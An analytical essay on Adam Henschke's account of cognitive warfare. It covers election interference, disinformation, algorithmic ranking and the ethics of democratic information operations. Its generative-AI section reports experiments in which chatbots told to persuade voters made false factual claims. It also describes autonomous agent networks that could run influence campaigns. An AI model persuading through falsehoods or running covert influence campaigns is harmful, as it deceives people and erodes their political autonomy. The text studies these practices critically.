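# Adam Henschke on information warfare, disinformation and cognitive security

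## What Henschke means by cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is conflict in which one side tries to change what a population believes, and so how it acts, using information more than physical force. The phrase goes back to at least 1996, but Dick's literature review, *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, found that 94% of the scholarly writing on the subject had appeared since 2021, with no agreement yet on what the phrase covers.

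Adam Henschke is an applied ethicist who has tried to define cognitive warfare and determine when, if ever, a democracy may engage in it. He is research director and assistant professor in the philosophy section of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and he writes on national security, intelligence, surveillance and information technology. Routledge published his book *Cognitive Warfare: Grey Matters in Contemporary Political Conflict* in August 2024, though it is dated 2025. The first part covers concepts, the second covers the history of information conflict (between states, within them, and through new technologies), and the third covers ethics.

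### Some terms

An information operation is an organised effort, by a state or anyone else, to change what a group of people believes or does by controlling the information that reaches it. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading. If the person spreading it does not know this, it is misinformation. For example, if a man invents a story about burned ballots and his aunt believes it and forwards it, he is spreading disinformation and she is spreading misinformation.

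Propaganda is messaging designed to win people to a cause or turn them against one, and it may be entirely true. Some writers call material shared to do harm malinformation, whether or not it is true. Niklas Serning, a psychologist and British Army officer, argues in *Dark Pragmatism and the Ethics of Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that Western governments should worry more about malinformation than about falsehood as such.

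Cognitive security is the protection of people's ability to form beliefs and make decisions without covert manipulation. The literature review *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* defines it much more strictly, as a condition in which malign influence "is incapable of altering human cognition", a standard no actual population is likely to meet. Henschke does not use the term "cognitive security" in the book's seventh chapter, *Grey Matters in Technologies* (2025), or in an interview about the book, the University of Twente's *How Big Tech is weaponising public opinion*. He describes what he wants to protect as human dignity and political autonomy.

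### The definition, piece by piece

In that interview, Henschke defines cognitive warfare as the use of "sustained narratives, propaganda, and disinformation" against civilians, who "predominantly lose faith in political and social institutions" as a result.

"Sustained" keeps out the single lie. If an official makes up a story about a rival on the eve of a vote and never repeats it, that is disinformation, possibly very damaging disinformation, and it is still too brief to count. (How long is long enough, the definition leaves open.)

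The list of means excludes cyberattacks that only steal data, as intelligence services routinely do to one another. The theft becomes part of cognitive warfare once somebody uses the stolen files to tell the public a story.

Cognitive warfare targets civilians, so deceiving an enemy army doesn't count either. A general who uses inflatable tanks to mislead enemy scouts is practising an old form of military deception, and isn't trying to affect the scouts' trust in their parliament.

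The reference to institutions matters most because it separates cognitive warfare from ordinary campaigning. Candidates spend months telling voters that the other side is dishonest or incompetent, but a voter can believe all of it and still trust the ballot, the courts and the next election. For Henschke, the danger is the slow degradation of the institutions themselves, whichever party wins.

The definition doesn't limit who can wage cognitive warfare, so a president or a television network can do it, not just a foreign spy agency. It doesn't mention technology, although Henschke elsewhere calls information and communication technologies "a defining feature" of cognitive warfare while warning against reducing it to them. It also leaves out intention, which causes problems later.

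Dick proposes a broader definition, which covers soldiers as well as civilians, and physical force ("kinetic" means) as well as messages. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* likewise includes economic, diplomatic and military action, up to major combat operations, when the aim is to affect an opponent's perceptions and decisions. Under these definitions, an air raid meant to frighten a government into negotiating could count as cognitive warfare. Henschke's concept includes a much narrower range of means and concerns a particular kind of damage.

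Cognitive warfare is officially a neutral term. Henschke says that it can also support political institutions, and in the abstract of the book's ninth chapter, *Foundational Moral and Political Values*, he even speaks of how to do it "well". But his wording fits this neutrality badly. A campaign that strengthens people's trust in their courts does not make them lose faith in anything, so only the word "predominantly" leaves room for supportive campaigns. The underlying neutral concept seems to be something like a sustained information campaign that aims to raise or lower civilians' faith in institutions. That is coherent, but it means that a public broadcaster's long series on why the vote count is reliable counts as benign cognitive warfare, and few people would call that warfare at all. It seems better to accept this oddity than to let the label settle whether cognitive warfare is wrong,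 because Henschke needs that question open when he asks what democracies may do.

### Miller's version

The philosopher Seumas Miller takes a different starting point. In *Cognitive warfare* (2023), he describes a practice that grew out of military psychological operations and information warfare and relies heavily on new technology, including AI. It targets entire populations, using increasingly refined psychological manipulation to change how they think more than to change particular beliefs. It aims to destabilise institutions, often by first attacking those that supply a society with knowledge, such as news organisations and universities. Miller also stresses division. Unlike the Soviet Union, which promoted a doctrine, today's attacker may have none and simply promote far-left and far-right views at the same time.

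Henschke has himself come close to Miller's account. Burke and Henschke (2023), in *I KNOW MY TRUTH… NOW TELL ME YOURS*, a paper on the Russian invasion of Ukraine, distinguished information warfare, which controls the flow of information, from cognitive warfare, which shapes how people think and react to information. Henschke's later definition focuses instead on loss of faith in institutions, so some campaigns fit one account better than the other. A crude radio campaign that convinces listeners through repetition that the courts are corrupt fits Henschke's later definition well but Miller's account only loosely. A clever campaign that sets two ethnic groups against each other without mentioning any institution fits Miller's better.

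They also differ on who wages cognitive warfare. Miller focuses mostly on authoritarian states acting covertly against liberal democracies, though he does give the erosion of trust in American electoral institutions in 2020 as an example of institutional harm. An earlier paper by Henschke, Sussex and O'Connor (2020), *Countering foreign interference*, also framed the threat as foreign, but in the book a democracy's own leaders can wage cognitive warfare.

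Miller thinks cognitive warfare is not yet literally war. It has not killed people on a large scale, taken territory or overthrown a state's political order, so he classes it as conflict short of war. He allows that the psychological and institutional damage could in principle become severe enough to count as war. Henschke's definition, by contrast, describes a type of campaign without specifying how much harm it must do.

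### Russia in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded. It began in 2013 with commentary on Russian affairs and added the United States in mid-2014. Its staff ran "sock puppets", several false identities with one person behind them. According to the indictment that special counsel Robert Mueller brought in 2018, which Henschke quotes at length, they posed as Americans on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and ran group pages with names like Secured Borders, Blacktivist, United Muslims of America and Heart of Texas. By 2016 many of these groups had hundreds of thousands of followers. The operators bought advertisements, promoted real rallies and corresponded with real Trump campaigners in Florida, who took them for fellow citizens. (Henschke's main text has agents doing much of this from inside the United States. The indictment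 in his own notes has them based in Russia, pretending to be activists who lived in America and could never quite make it to the meeting.)

Separately, two units of Russian military intelligence stole and published Democratic emails. Unit 26165 tricked an aide of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, into changing Podesta's password through a malicious link, and took more than fifty thousand emails. It also broke into the party's congressional campaign committee and the Democratic National Committee. Unit 74455 publicized the stolen emails through its website DCLeaks and fake Facebook accounts. These attracted little interest, so it turned to WikiLeaks, which published the national committee's emails in July and Podesta's in thirty-four batches, about one a day from 7 October until the election.

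The emails were mostly genuine. The Russians stamped some earlier files "confidential" or "secret" to make them look more exciting. But the messages in which party officials sided with Clinton against her rival Bernie Sanders were real, and the committee's chair resigned over them.

The Russian accounts posing as Americans fit Henschke's definition fairly easily. The operation targeted civilians for years, and even a post that showed only a flag was disinformation about who was speaking. Henschke uses *Zersetzung*, German for "decomposition", to mean the deliberate breaking up of a political community. He argues that citizens who are turned against each other for long enough also lose trust in their shared institutions. This is his answer to doubts about whether a page like Heart of Texas attacked anyone's faith in an institution. Whether the Russian campaign changed votes or attitudes is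 a separate question.

The emails are harder to fit to the definition. They were not disinformation, so the definition's three means have to be alternatives, and propaganda built from true documents must be enough. Even then, if a disgruntled employee had given the same emails to a newspaper and it had printed them, Sanders's supporters would have lost just as much faith in the party, but hardly anyone would call it warfare. The Russian case differs because a foreign service stole the emails, hid its part, and timed the releases to do harm. None of these features is in the definition, but they matter as evidence of purpose. In October 2016 the American intelligence agencies said publicly that the thefts and disclosures were "intended to interfere with the US election process".

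### The denial of the 2020 result

Henschke's "paradigm example" is domestic. In 2016, Donald Trump refused to promise that he would accept defeat. Between May and October 2020, he posted at least 40 times that the coming election would be fraudulent. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote by mail during the pandemic, and many states counted those ballots late. Commentators had therefore predicted by early September that Trump would lead on election night and then fall behind, and he did. At 2:30 a.m. on election night, he told his supporters that he had won and that the count was "a major fraud in our nation".

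In the following weeks, Trump's allies claimed that voting machines had switched votes, that the late Hugo Chávez of Venezuela had been involved, and that someone had changed the totals by Italian satellite. Henschke grants that these stories were largely incoherent. But they all supported the same conclusion, that Americans could not trust their elections, and this is what the word "narrative" adds to his definition. On 6 January 2021, up to 10,000 rioters entered the Capitol grounds and more than 800 got inside the building, delaying the formal count of the electoral votes.

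Henschke thinks the claims of fraud in the 2020 election can't all have come from honest concern about election security, and the record supports him. Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said that his department had no evidence of fraud that could have changed the outcome. Of 62 lawsuits challenging the election, 61 failed, some for lack of standing and some on the merits, and some of the judges who ruled against Trump were his own appointees. Henschke writes that none succeeded, but one did, in a Pennsylvania case about a deadline for voters to supply identification. Fox News agreed to pay $787.5 million to Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, to avoid a defamation trial. Internal messages that came out in the case showed that many people at Fox did not believe the fraud stories while the network was airing them to win back viewers from more extreme channels.

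Henschke gets two details wrong. He dates the Fox settlement to 2022, but it came in April 2023. He also says that a Republican House voted 57–43 to acquit Trump after his second impeachment. The Senate held the trial, in February 2021, and the 57 votes were for conviction, ten short of the required two thirds. The second error matters a little because he is describing how institutions responded, and a majority of senators found Trump guilty.

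Since Henschke wrote, Trump has won the 2024 election and the special counsel has dropped the federal prosecutions of him. In January 2025 Trump pardoned most of the people convicted over the attack on the Capitol and commuted the sentences of others. The classification can still rest on the court rulings and the Fox messages, which have not changed, and should not depend on what the government of the day says about the affair.

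This case is also the best illustration of what Henschke means by "grey matters", his name for situations in which the usual lines blur. The line between state and citizen blurred when the head of the government, speaking as president, candidate and injured party at once, told the public that the government was plotting against him through the FBI and a "deep state". When private companies banned him from their platforms, his supporters believed the state was behind the bans. The line between foreign and domestic blurred too, since Henschke thinks it highly likely that foreign actors were helping to spread the confusion. So did the line between speech and action. A speech sent people to the Capitol, their arrests became material for new speeches, and believers took every official refutation as further proof of the plot. This creates a practical problem, because a democracy has very different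 rules for a hostile foreign service and for a citizen with an opinion, and here it isn't obvious which to apply.

### Does it take intent?

In the definition, civilians are targeted "so that" they lose faith. "So that" can introduce either a purpose or a result, and the difference matters a good deal.

If cognitive warfare requires a purpose, Fox probably doesn't qualify. Rupert Murdoch, whose family controls the network, agreed in his deposition that "it is not red or blue, it is green", and Henschke hopes that nobody there meant to destroy American democracy. Trump might not qualify either. Henschke declines to decide whether Trump was psychologically unable to accept that he had lost or saw an advantage in denying it, and he puts people's explicit intentions beyond the scope of the book. It would be strange for the status of a paradigm case to depend on a question that Henschke refuses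 to answer.

If the words introduce only a result, both still count as cognitive warfare, but so do many other things. The Watergate reporting would count, because the reporters told civilians a sustained story that caused Americans to lose faith in the presidency.

Dick concludes from her review that intent matters for judging an operation legally and ethically but should not be part of its definition. Her own definition nonetheless ends with a purpose, "to achieve a strategic advantage", which suggests that intent is difficult to leave out entirely.

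In practice Henschke relies on what the campaigners knew. He faults the people who led the denial campaign because they knew the story was false, or kept themselves ignorant, and pushed it anyway at the expense of the institutions. That condition covers Fox whatever its motive, and it excludes the Watergate reporters. It does not cover the hacked emails, which were true, so including them depends on the Russians' purpose. The definition therefore seems to need a clause that Henschke does not state explicitly, requiring that the campaigner either intend the damage or spread claims that he knows are false or has deliberately avoided finding out are false.

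Akanksha Sharma raises a related problem. Reviewing the book in *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), published by the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, she praises it warmly but finds the boundaries between persuasion, propaganda and warfare "frustratingly porous", since real operations overlap with political speech, journalism and activism. She asks when aggressive political messaging becomes cognitive warfare, and wanted more guidance on this than Henschke gives.

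Henschke can reply that the boundary really is porous, and that he named the book after this. His definition is also more helpful than Sharma allows, because it at least shows where to look. "My opponent is a crook" attacks a person, while "Any count that I lose is rigged" attacks the count, and someone who repeats the second claim for months despite 61 court defeats meets the definition on any reading. Many statements, such as "the judge who ruled against me is corrupt", do some of both, and the definition shows what makes them closer to cognitive warfare but not how close is enough. It also can't separate the honest activist from the malicious one when both spend years telling the public that the police take bribes. To do that, Henschke has to ask whether the campaign treats its audience as tools or helps them to govern themselves, and his definition leaves out those questions of dignity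 and autonomy.

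## How online campaigns influence people, and what algorithms and AI add

Henschke thinks that campaigns like Russia's in 2016 cause harm, but he doesn't claim that anyone can trace a particular person's harm to a particular post. He takes his model of how such campaigns work from the study of terrorism.

### Stochastic influence

Hardly any of the many people who have seen extremist propaganda online go on to attack anyone, but those who do have often read a good deal of it. Writers on "stochastic terrorism" explain this in terms of probability ("stochastic" means random, but with a pattern that statistics can describe). If a speaker with a huge audience keeps calling for violence, nobody can predict which listener will act, but the speaker has made it more likely that someone will.

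One of Henschke's examples is Islamic State, which used social media to publicise its declaration of a caliphate in June 2014. This helped to draw foreign fighters to Iraq and Syria, and the group's propaganda inspired lone attackers in other countries. Henschke warns against overrating social media's role, since the group's fortunes depended heavily on winning and losing battles. Another example is the 2019 attack on Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. The killer, who broadcast the attack live, cited as an inspiration the man who had killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The FBI later arrested a New York man who had shared the Christchurch video, taken part in white supremacist Facebook groups and discussed violence with his cousin. It would be hard to prove that the Christchurch attack caused his plans, but Henschke finds it "statistically sensible" to say that it influenced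 them.

As an invented example, suppose that one person in a million would commit a violent act in a given year, and that a message raises this to two in a million. If ten million people see the message, the expected number of acts rises from ten to twenty. The message causes ten extra acts, but no investigator could say which ten, because each attacker might have acted anyway.

The example assumes that the message doubled the risk. In practice someone has to establish this, usually by comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't, or one year with another. If ten attacks a year is normal, chance alone will produce twenty or more in only about one year in 300, so a jump to twenty would be good evidence that something had changed. If the message had raised the expected number only to twelve, the count would be almost no evidence of the change. Stochastic influence can therefore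 be real but undetectable, which is a reason to be cautious about both denying and asserting it.

The comparison is easy in one of Henschke's cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a theory spread online that 5G phone signals were helping the virus, and people set fire to at least 77 mobile towers in the United Kingdom. People have few other reasons to burn a mobile tower, so the theory very probably raised the rate of such fires from near zero. The comparison is much harder for elections, because tens of millions of people vote every time, for many different reasons.

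### Cambridge Analytica

Henschke extends the idea from violence to voting through psychographic profiling, which means sorting people by inferred personality and attitudes to tailor messages to them. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, which grew out of Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL), a British company that ran influence operations mostly for militaries. The Mercer family, American political donors, put at least $15 million into Cambridge Analytica after an introduction from Steve Bannon, later the chief executive of Trump's 2016 campaign.

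The researchers began with focus groups to learn what a population cared about. They then guessed what might sway people, tested those guesses on online panels, and used Facebook profiles to build a model for predicting how others would respond.

Most of the people in the Facebook data had never agreed to take part. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a personality quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife, which collected data on its users and on their Facebook friends as well. Henschke reports that 53 people used it in Australia and that this led to the gathering of data on about 310,000. (That would be nearly 6,000 friends each, more than the 5,000 that Facebook allows, so many of the 310,000 were presumably friends of users in other countries.)

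In the 2016 Brexit referendum, the Vote Leave campaign worked with AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with close ties to SCL. Together they sent more than a hundred advertisements with 1,433 different messages, aimed at a few million voters and often meant to make them angry.

Henschke takes nearly all of this account from a book by Christopher Wylie, a former employee who became a whistleblower. Wylie thinks the profiling decided the referendum. Henschke claims only that profiling can shift enough people to affect an outcome, in the stochastic sense. Wylie knew the company from the inside, but he isn't a neutral judge of how well its methods worked, because his warning, like the company's sales pitch, depends on the belief that profiling was powerful.

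Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, was in a better position to judge because her office, which enforces data protection law, had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In a letter to Parliament, she confirmed much of the story (ICO, 2020). Kogan's company had supplied SCL with data on about 30 million American voters. SCL had matched the data to names, addresses and voting records, predicted people's personalities and partisanship, and looked for clusters of similar people to target.

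But the tools were mostly free software that any data scientist could download. Denham thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and she found that the company's staff doubted them too. The company's boast that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults looked like an exaggeration.

She was blunter about Brexit. Kogan had passed on data about American voters, so nobody could have used it in the referendum. Cambridge Analytica did a little work on the UK Independence Party's membership list for a separate campaign, Leave.EU, and seems to have done nothing else. AggregateIQ used data that Vote Leave supplied and Facebook's standard tools, including "lookalike audiences", people Facebook judges similar to those on a list.

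Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the press had misread a letter of limited scope as clearing the Leave campaigns. That seems fair, since Denham's office had already fined both, and she wasn't investigating whether the advertisements had changed votes. Still, the letter seriously weakens the Brexit part of Henschke's argument, and he doesn't discuss it. Without the psychographic data, the case is one of ordinary online advertising by a domestic campaign. His objection that the company took people's data without their consent still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether the profiling worked.

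### Harm, or only intent?

Henschke acknowledges that the evidence of an effect on votes in the American election is weak too. He quotes Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, who called the Internet Research Agency the least effective part of the Russian effort and thought it unlikely to have had "any discernible effect" on how Americans voted. Henschke replies that Bannon and the Russians also wanted Zersetzung, the breaking up of the political community through mistrust and chaos. He relies on Wylie again for Bannon's aim, and for the Russians' he cites a 2013 article by two officers, Chekinov and Bogdanov, on how propaganda can demoralise a country and so give an attacker an opening. He concludes that "on the stochastic analysis" the operations had "a profound effect in disintegrating the political community in the US".

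This doesn't follow. Bannon's ambitions and a military article show what people hoped to achieve, which helps to classify the campaigns but not to measure their effects. The stochastic analysis explains why nobody could trace any damage to particular posts, but it gives no reason to think there was damage, let alone profound damage.

In *AI in the age of distrust*, the legal scholar Henning Lahmann (2024) makes the same complaint about the whole field. He accepts that Russia and China have tried hard to influence Western opinion, but he finds very little evidence that they have changed anyone's behaviour. He also argues that new information, true or false, tends to influence people only when it connects with what they already believe. Henschke agrees that campaigns exploit existing beliefs, but he doesn't draw the awkward conclusion that a campaign has less to change in people who already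 agree with it.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tried to measure the effect. They linked surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts of every account they followed on Twitter. The polling company YouGov surveyed these people in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to count the Russian posts that could have appeared in each person's feed, and checked whether people with more of these posts had changed their minds more.

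The researchers estimate that about 32 million American users could have seen at least one such post. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Trump, were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

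The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's views on the issues, in polarisation or in voting. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. A large effect on votes is therefore very unlikely, though a small one is possible.

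Small effects are normal in campaigning. Eady and colleagues point to experiments in which Facebook advertisements and campaign videos shifted vote choice by around 0.7 points. If Vote Leave's messages had worked that well on three million people, they would have moved about 21,000 of them, and Leave won by more than 1.2 million votes. (This is a rough comparison, since the experiments were not about Brexit.)

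The Twitter study covers one platform in one election, before generative AI was in wide use. The researchers couldn't see which posts people had read, and they didn't study the hacked emails. The study also doesn't test most of Henschke's reply. The researchers measured polarisation by how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton stood on the issues, not by hatred of neighbours or distrust of the vote count. And a survey of 1,496 people is too small to detect a rise in something as rare as political violence. Zersetzung therefore remains untested here, although posts that didn't shift opinions even on tariffs seem a little unlikely to have broken down a society.

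Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that its campaign had worked, because this made them doubt the 2016 result and perhaps readier to believe in fraud in 2020. They did not measure this. If it is true, it is uncomfortable for Henschke, since telling the public that the trolls had a profound effect would help produce that effect.

### Ranking and outrage

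A platform's ranking system gives extra reach to posts it predicts will hold attention. In his University of Twente interview, Henschke calls such algorithmic content "a force multiplier in driving engagement". He thinks anger and outrage hold attention best, so people see a lot of both and come to regard fellow citizens as enemies. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

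Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (final version published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*), tested whether hostile posts make people more hostile. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

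Participants then rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate the size of each shift with about three years of the long-term growth in partisan dislike in the United States. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

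That is good evidence for what Henschke says about the harm hostile content does, at least over a week, but weaker evidence for what he says about attention. People whose feeds had lost most of the hostile posts didn't significantly reduce their time on X or their liking and sharing. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

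In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how X's own ranking affects people, which Piccardi and colleagues' experiment couldn't show because they changed the feeds themselves. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved to the right on policy priorities. They also became more pro-Kremlin about the war in Ukraine, a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations. They did not come to dislike the other party more.

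Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. This could explain why researchers who switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects.

So ranking increases engagement and can move opinion, but whether it turns citizens against each other seems to depend on what it promotes. Neither experiment on X involved an organised campaign. Moscow would welcome a drift towards the Kremlin's view of Ukraine, but nothing in the experiment suggests that Moscow produced it. Amplification also depends on how much material there is to amplify, and in 2016 the Russian contribution was about 4 posts a day.

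### What generative AI adds

Henschke writes very little about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video. In his chapter on technology, he describes AI as a tool for profiling people, and in the interview he talks about ranking. Most of the evidence on AI-generated persuasion has appeared since he wrote the book.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points. Telling them to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised this to almost 11 points but also made them less truthful, with the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o falling from roughly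 80% to 60%. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. These models are now old, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

These results fit poorly with the theory behind Cambridge Analytica that a campaign wins by finding each person's psychological weak spot. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, some of them false, rather than telling stories or appealing to people's morals.

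Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That shift is much larger than political advertising usually achieves. Roughly a third of the effect in these experiments lasted more than a month.

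But Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics, because the participants had agreed to the conversation and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Suppose it contacted ten million people and 1% of them chatted for six minutes. Even if those 100,000 reacted just as the likely Trump voters did, a month later they would have moved by a little over one point on average, and the other 9.9 million not at all. People already consult popular chatbots every day, so the owner of one is probably better placed to persuade the public than a foreign agency with fake accounts.

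Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly counted uses of AI rather than measured its effects. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, cite an analysis that found AI-generated election content in 80% of the 50 countries that held national elections in 2024. The analysts judged 69% of the cases harmful, for instance because they spread misleading stories, but this doesn't show whether the content changed anyone's vote. In Slovakia in 2023, somebody used a deepfake (a synthetic recording of a real person) against Michal Šimečka, the liberal candidate for prime minister. Lahmann notes that Moscow was allegedly behind it, but doubts that one can easily infer from such cases that an election was swung. In experiments, political deepfakes have had only marginal effects on what people think of politicians.

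Campaigns have repeatedly used networks of automated accounts, but Farooq and de Vreese report that their effect on political behaviour remains understudied. AI could make these networks far more capable. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe software agents that could plan a campaign, write its posts, watch how people respond and adjust, without a human operator. The Internet Research Agency had to pay staff to run its false identities, whereas a network of these agents would be limited mainly by computing power. It could also make a fringe opinion look like the consensus. Loth and colleagues describe what such systems could do, but don't measure their effect on voters. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a review for journalism scholars, calls the evidence on impact "mixed".

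Henschke comes closest to discussing generative AI in a story about footage that he treats as real. Just before the 2020 election, documentary makers recorded Trump's friend Roger Stone saying that the thing to do was to claim victory, and "let's get right to the violence". When the recording came out, Stone said he believed someone had manipulated it, and compared himself to Kim Kardashian as a victim of doctored video. This defence becomes easier to believe as fakes improve. Loth and colleagues describe how this could lead people to discount all digital evidence because checking it takes too much effort.

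Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study that Farooq and de Vreese summarise, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed Canadian adults a short video on how people can use AI to make political disinformation. Afterwards, the viewers found both disinformation and real news less credible.

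## Whether democracies may use the same methods

According to the University of Twente interview, Henschke's book grew out of the question of whether cognitive warfare could be justifiable when the Netherlands uses it but unacceptable when Russia does. He answers that this depends on whether the campaign respects human dignity and political autonomy, so the same standard applies to both countries.

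### The argument and its exception

Henschke's case against such campaigns is that a democracy that runs them contradicts the values it claims to hold. Manipulating, deceiving or exploiting people, he argues, treats them like tools, which undermines their dignity. Liberal democracy rests on political autonomy, people's ability to decide what happens in their democracy, and distorting information or manipulating public opinion undermines that ability.

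The first step is close to Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary cases, such as a passenger using a bus driver to get to work, because the driver knows about this and has agreed to it. Someone who believes a lie can't agree to the liar's plan, because agreeing would require knowing about it.

Exploitation is harder to define than deception, but two campaigns that Henschke describes in his chapter on technology help to clarify it. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign got supporters to urge particular Facebook friends to register or vote, and about one in five of those friends did so. Strategic Communication Laboratories, the company behind Cambridge Analytica, looked for mental biases that might interact with hidden racial prejudice, and built messages to trigger them. Both campaigns used data to choose their targets, but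 the friends contacted by Obama's supporters could see who was asking and what for, and could refuse for ordinary reasons. The company's method worked best on people who didn't notice it.

Henschke also allows an exception in the University of Twente interview, where he accepts that a campaign may be justified when it leaves people better able to decide for themselves on good information, and when it strengthens institutions that make political autonomy possible. A campaign presumably has to do both. Suppose a government finds a small counting error that didn't affect an election's result, and hides it so that people keep trusting the count. Hiding the error supports an institution that people need to govern themselves, but leaves them less able to judge that institution, so it fails the first condition.

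Deception might sometimes make people better informed. Companies send their staff fake phishing emails to teach them to spot real ones. A government that did the same with fake news stories, and admitted it the next day, would seem to meet the exception while breaking the rule against deceiving people. Henschke could reply that people who have agreed to occasional tests, and soon learn the truth, are not being treated as mere tools. On that reading, the exception covers campaigns that respect dignity, and doesn't permit deception whenever the result is good for democracy. This seems the better reading, because a government can persuade itself that almost any lie is good for democracy.

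### Foreigners, autocracies and hidden sources

The argument's second step concerns a democracy's own people, but governments aim most of these operations at foreigners. An American lie to Filipinos doesn't directly reduce Americans' ability to govern themselves. It contradicts American values only if those values include respect for other people's autonomy.

Human dignity doesn't depend on citizenship, so the first test applies fully to foreigners. A government that condemns foreign meddling because a people should choose its own leaders has accepted a principle of autonomy that covers every people. It may still owe its own citizens more. For example, the Dutch government has to provide honest statistics for the Dutch but doesn't have to do so for Indonesians. That is a duty to help, though, and a government would find it much harder to limit the duty not to mislead people about their own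 politics to its own citizens.

People living under an autocracy still have some political autonomy to lose, since they decide whether to obey, complain, emigrate or protest, and bad information makes these decisions worse. But the second half of Henschke's exception applies differently there. A censorship office doesn't enable anyone's autonomy, so a campaign that truthfully undermines faith in it may be justified, although in Henschke's terms it is cognitive warfare. A campaign against the same country's hospitals would be harder to defend.

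True information from a hidden source can also violate dignity. Imagine that a foreign ministry secretly pays a local newspaper to report every real scandal in one party and none in the other. Each story is accurate, but readers who think the paper is independent will conclude that the second party is cleaner. If they knew who was paying, they would wonder what the paper had left out. An anonymous leaflet is less objectionable because its readers can see that the author is unnamed. The wrong is hiding the source to prevent doubts that people would otherwise have.

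### Is hypocrisy a moral fault?

Henschke's eighth chapter is about hypocrisy, and Routledge's table of contents lists "Why Inconsistency Matters" as part of its title. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Legislation As An Instrument Of Cognitive Warfare* notes that both Soviet and American political operations during the Cold War extended to elections, so critics can answer American complaints about election interference in 2016 by pointing out that Washington has done the same.

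This reply doesn't excuse Russia, because someone who does a wrong thing can still be right that it is wrong. Consistency also isn't much of a virtue by itself, since a government that announced it would deceive anyone it liked would be consistent.

A state that wants others to respect a rule is less persuasive once they have caught it breaking that rule. Henschke also sees a danger to the democracy itself. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, summarises his view that without norms for intelligence and information operations, democracies risk sliding into the abuses of authoritarian states.

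Henschke's argument implies that an operation would be wrong even if nobody ever discovered it, so the problem isn't only strategic. There are two good reasons to agree. The government would be claiming a protection for its own people that it denied to others, without a relevant difference between them. It would also be hiding the policy from its own voters, who can't approve or reject something they don't know about. This kind of hypocrisy is therefore a moral fault, more because it is unfair and secretive than because the government's actions contradict its words.

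A democracy can answer the charge by showing that what it does differs from what it condemns. Henschke doesn't think spies must behave like everyone else. According to the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Adam Henschke to launch new book at TU Delft*, a practice can be "exceptional to standard ethical norms but not exempt". The two values are meant to identify which differences matter. In March 2022 Russian networks spread a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, telling his troops to surrender. Sending accurate news into Russia is a different kind of act, even if the senders also hope to weaken a government.

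### Three cases

*The Civic Emergency of Cognitive Warfare*, an essay that draws on the book, says that for Henschke the difference between narrative and manipulation lies in the motive, not the method. That can't be quite right, since deception is a method and he objects to it. The essay also mentions that he uses the old distinction between white, grey and black propaganda. Roughly, white propaganda names its real source, grey propaganda hides it and black propaganda gives a false one. The three cases below include one of each. The verdicts on them apply Henschke's tests but are not his own.

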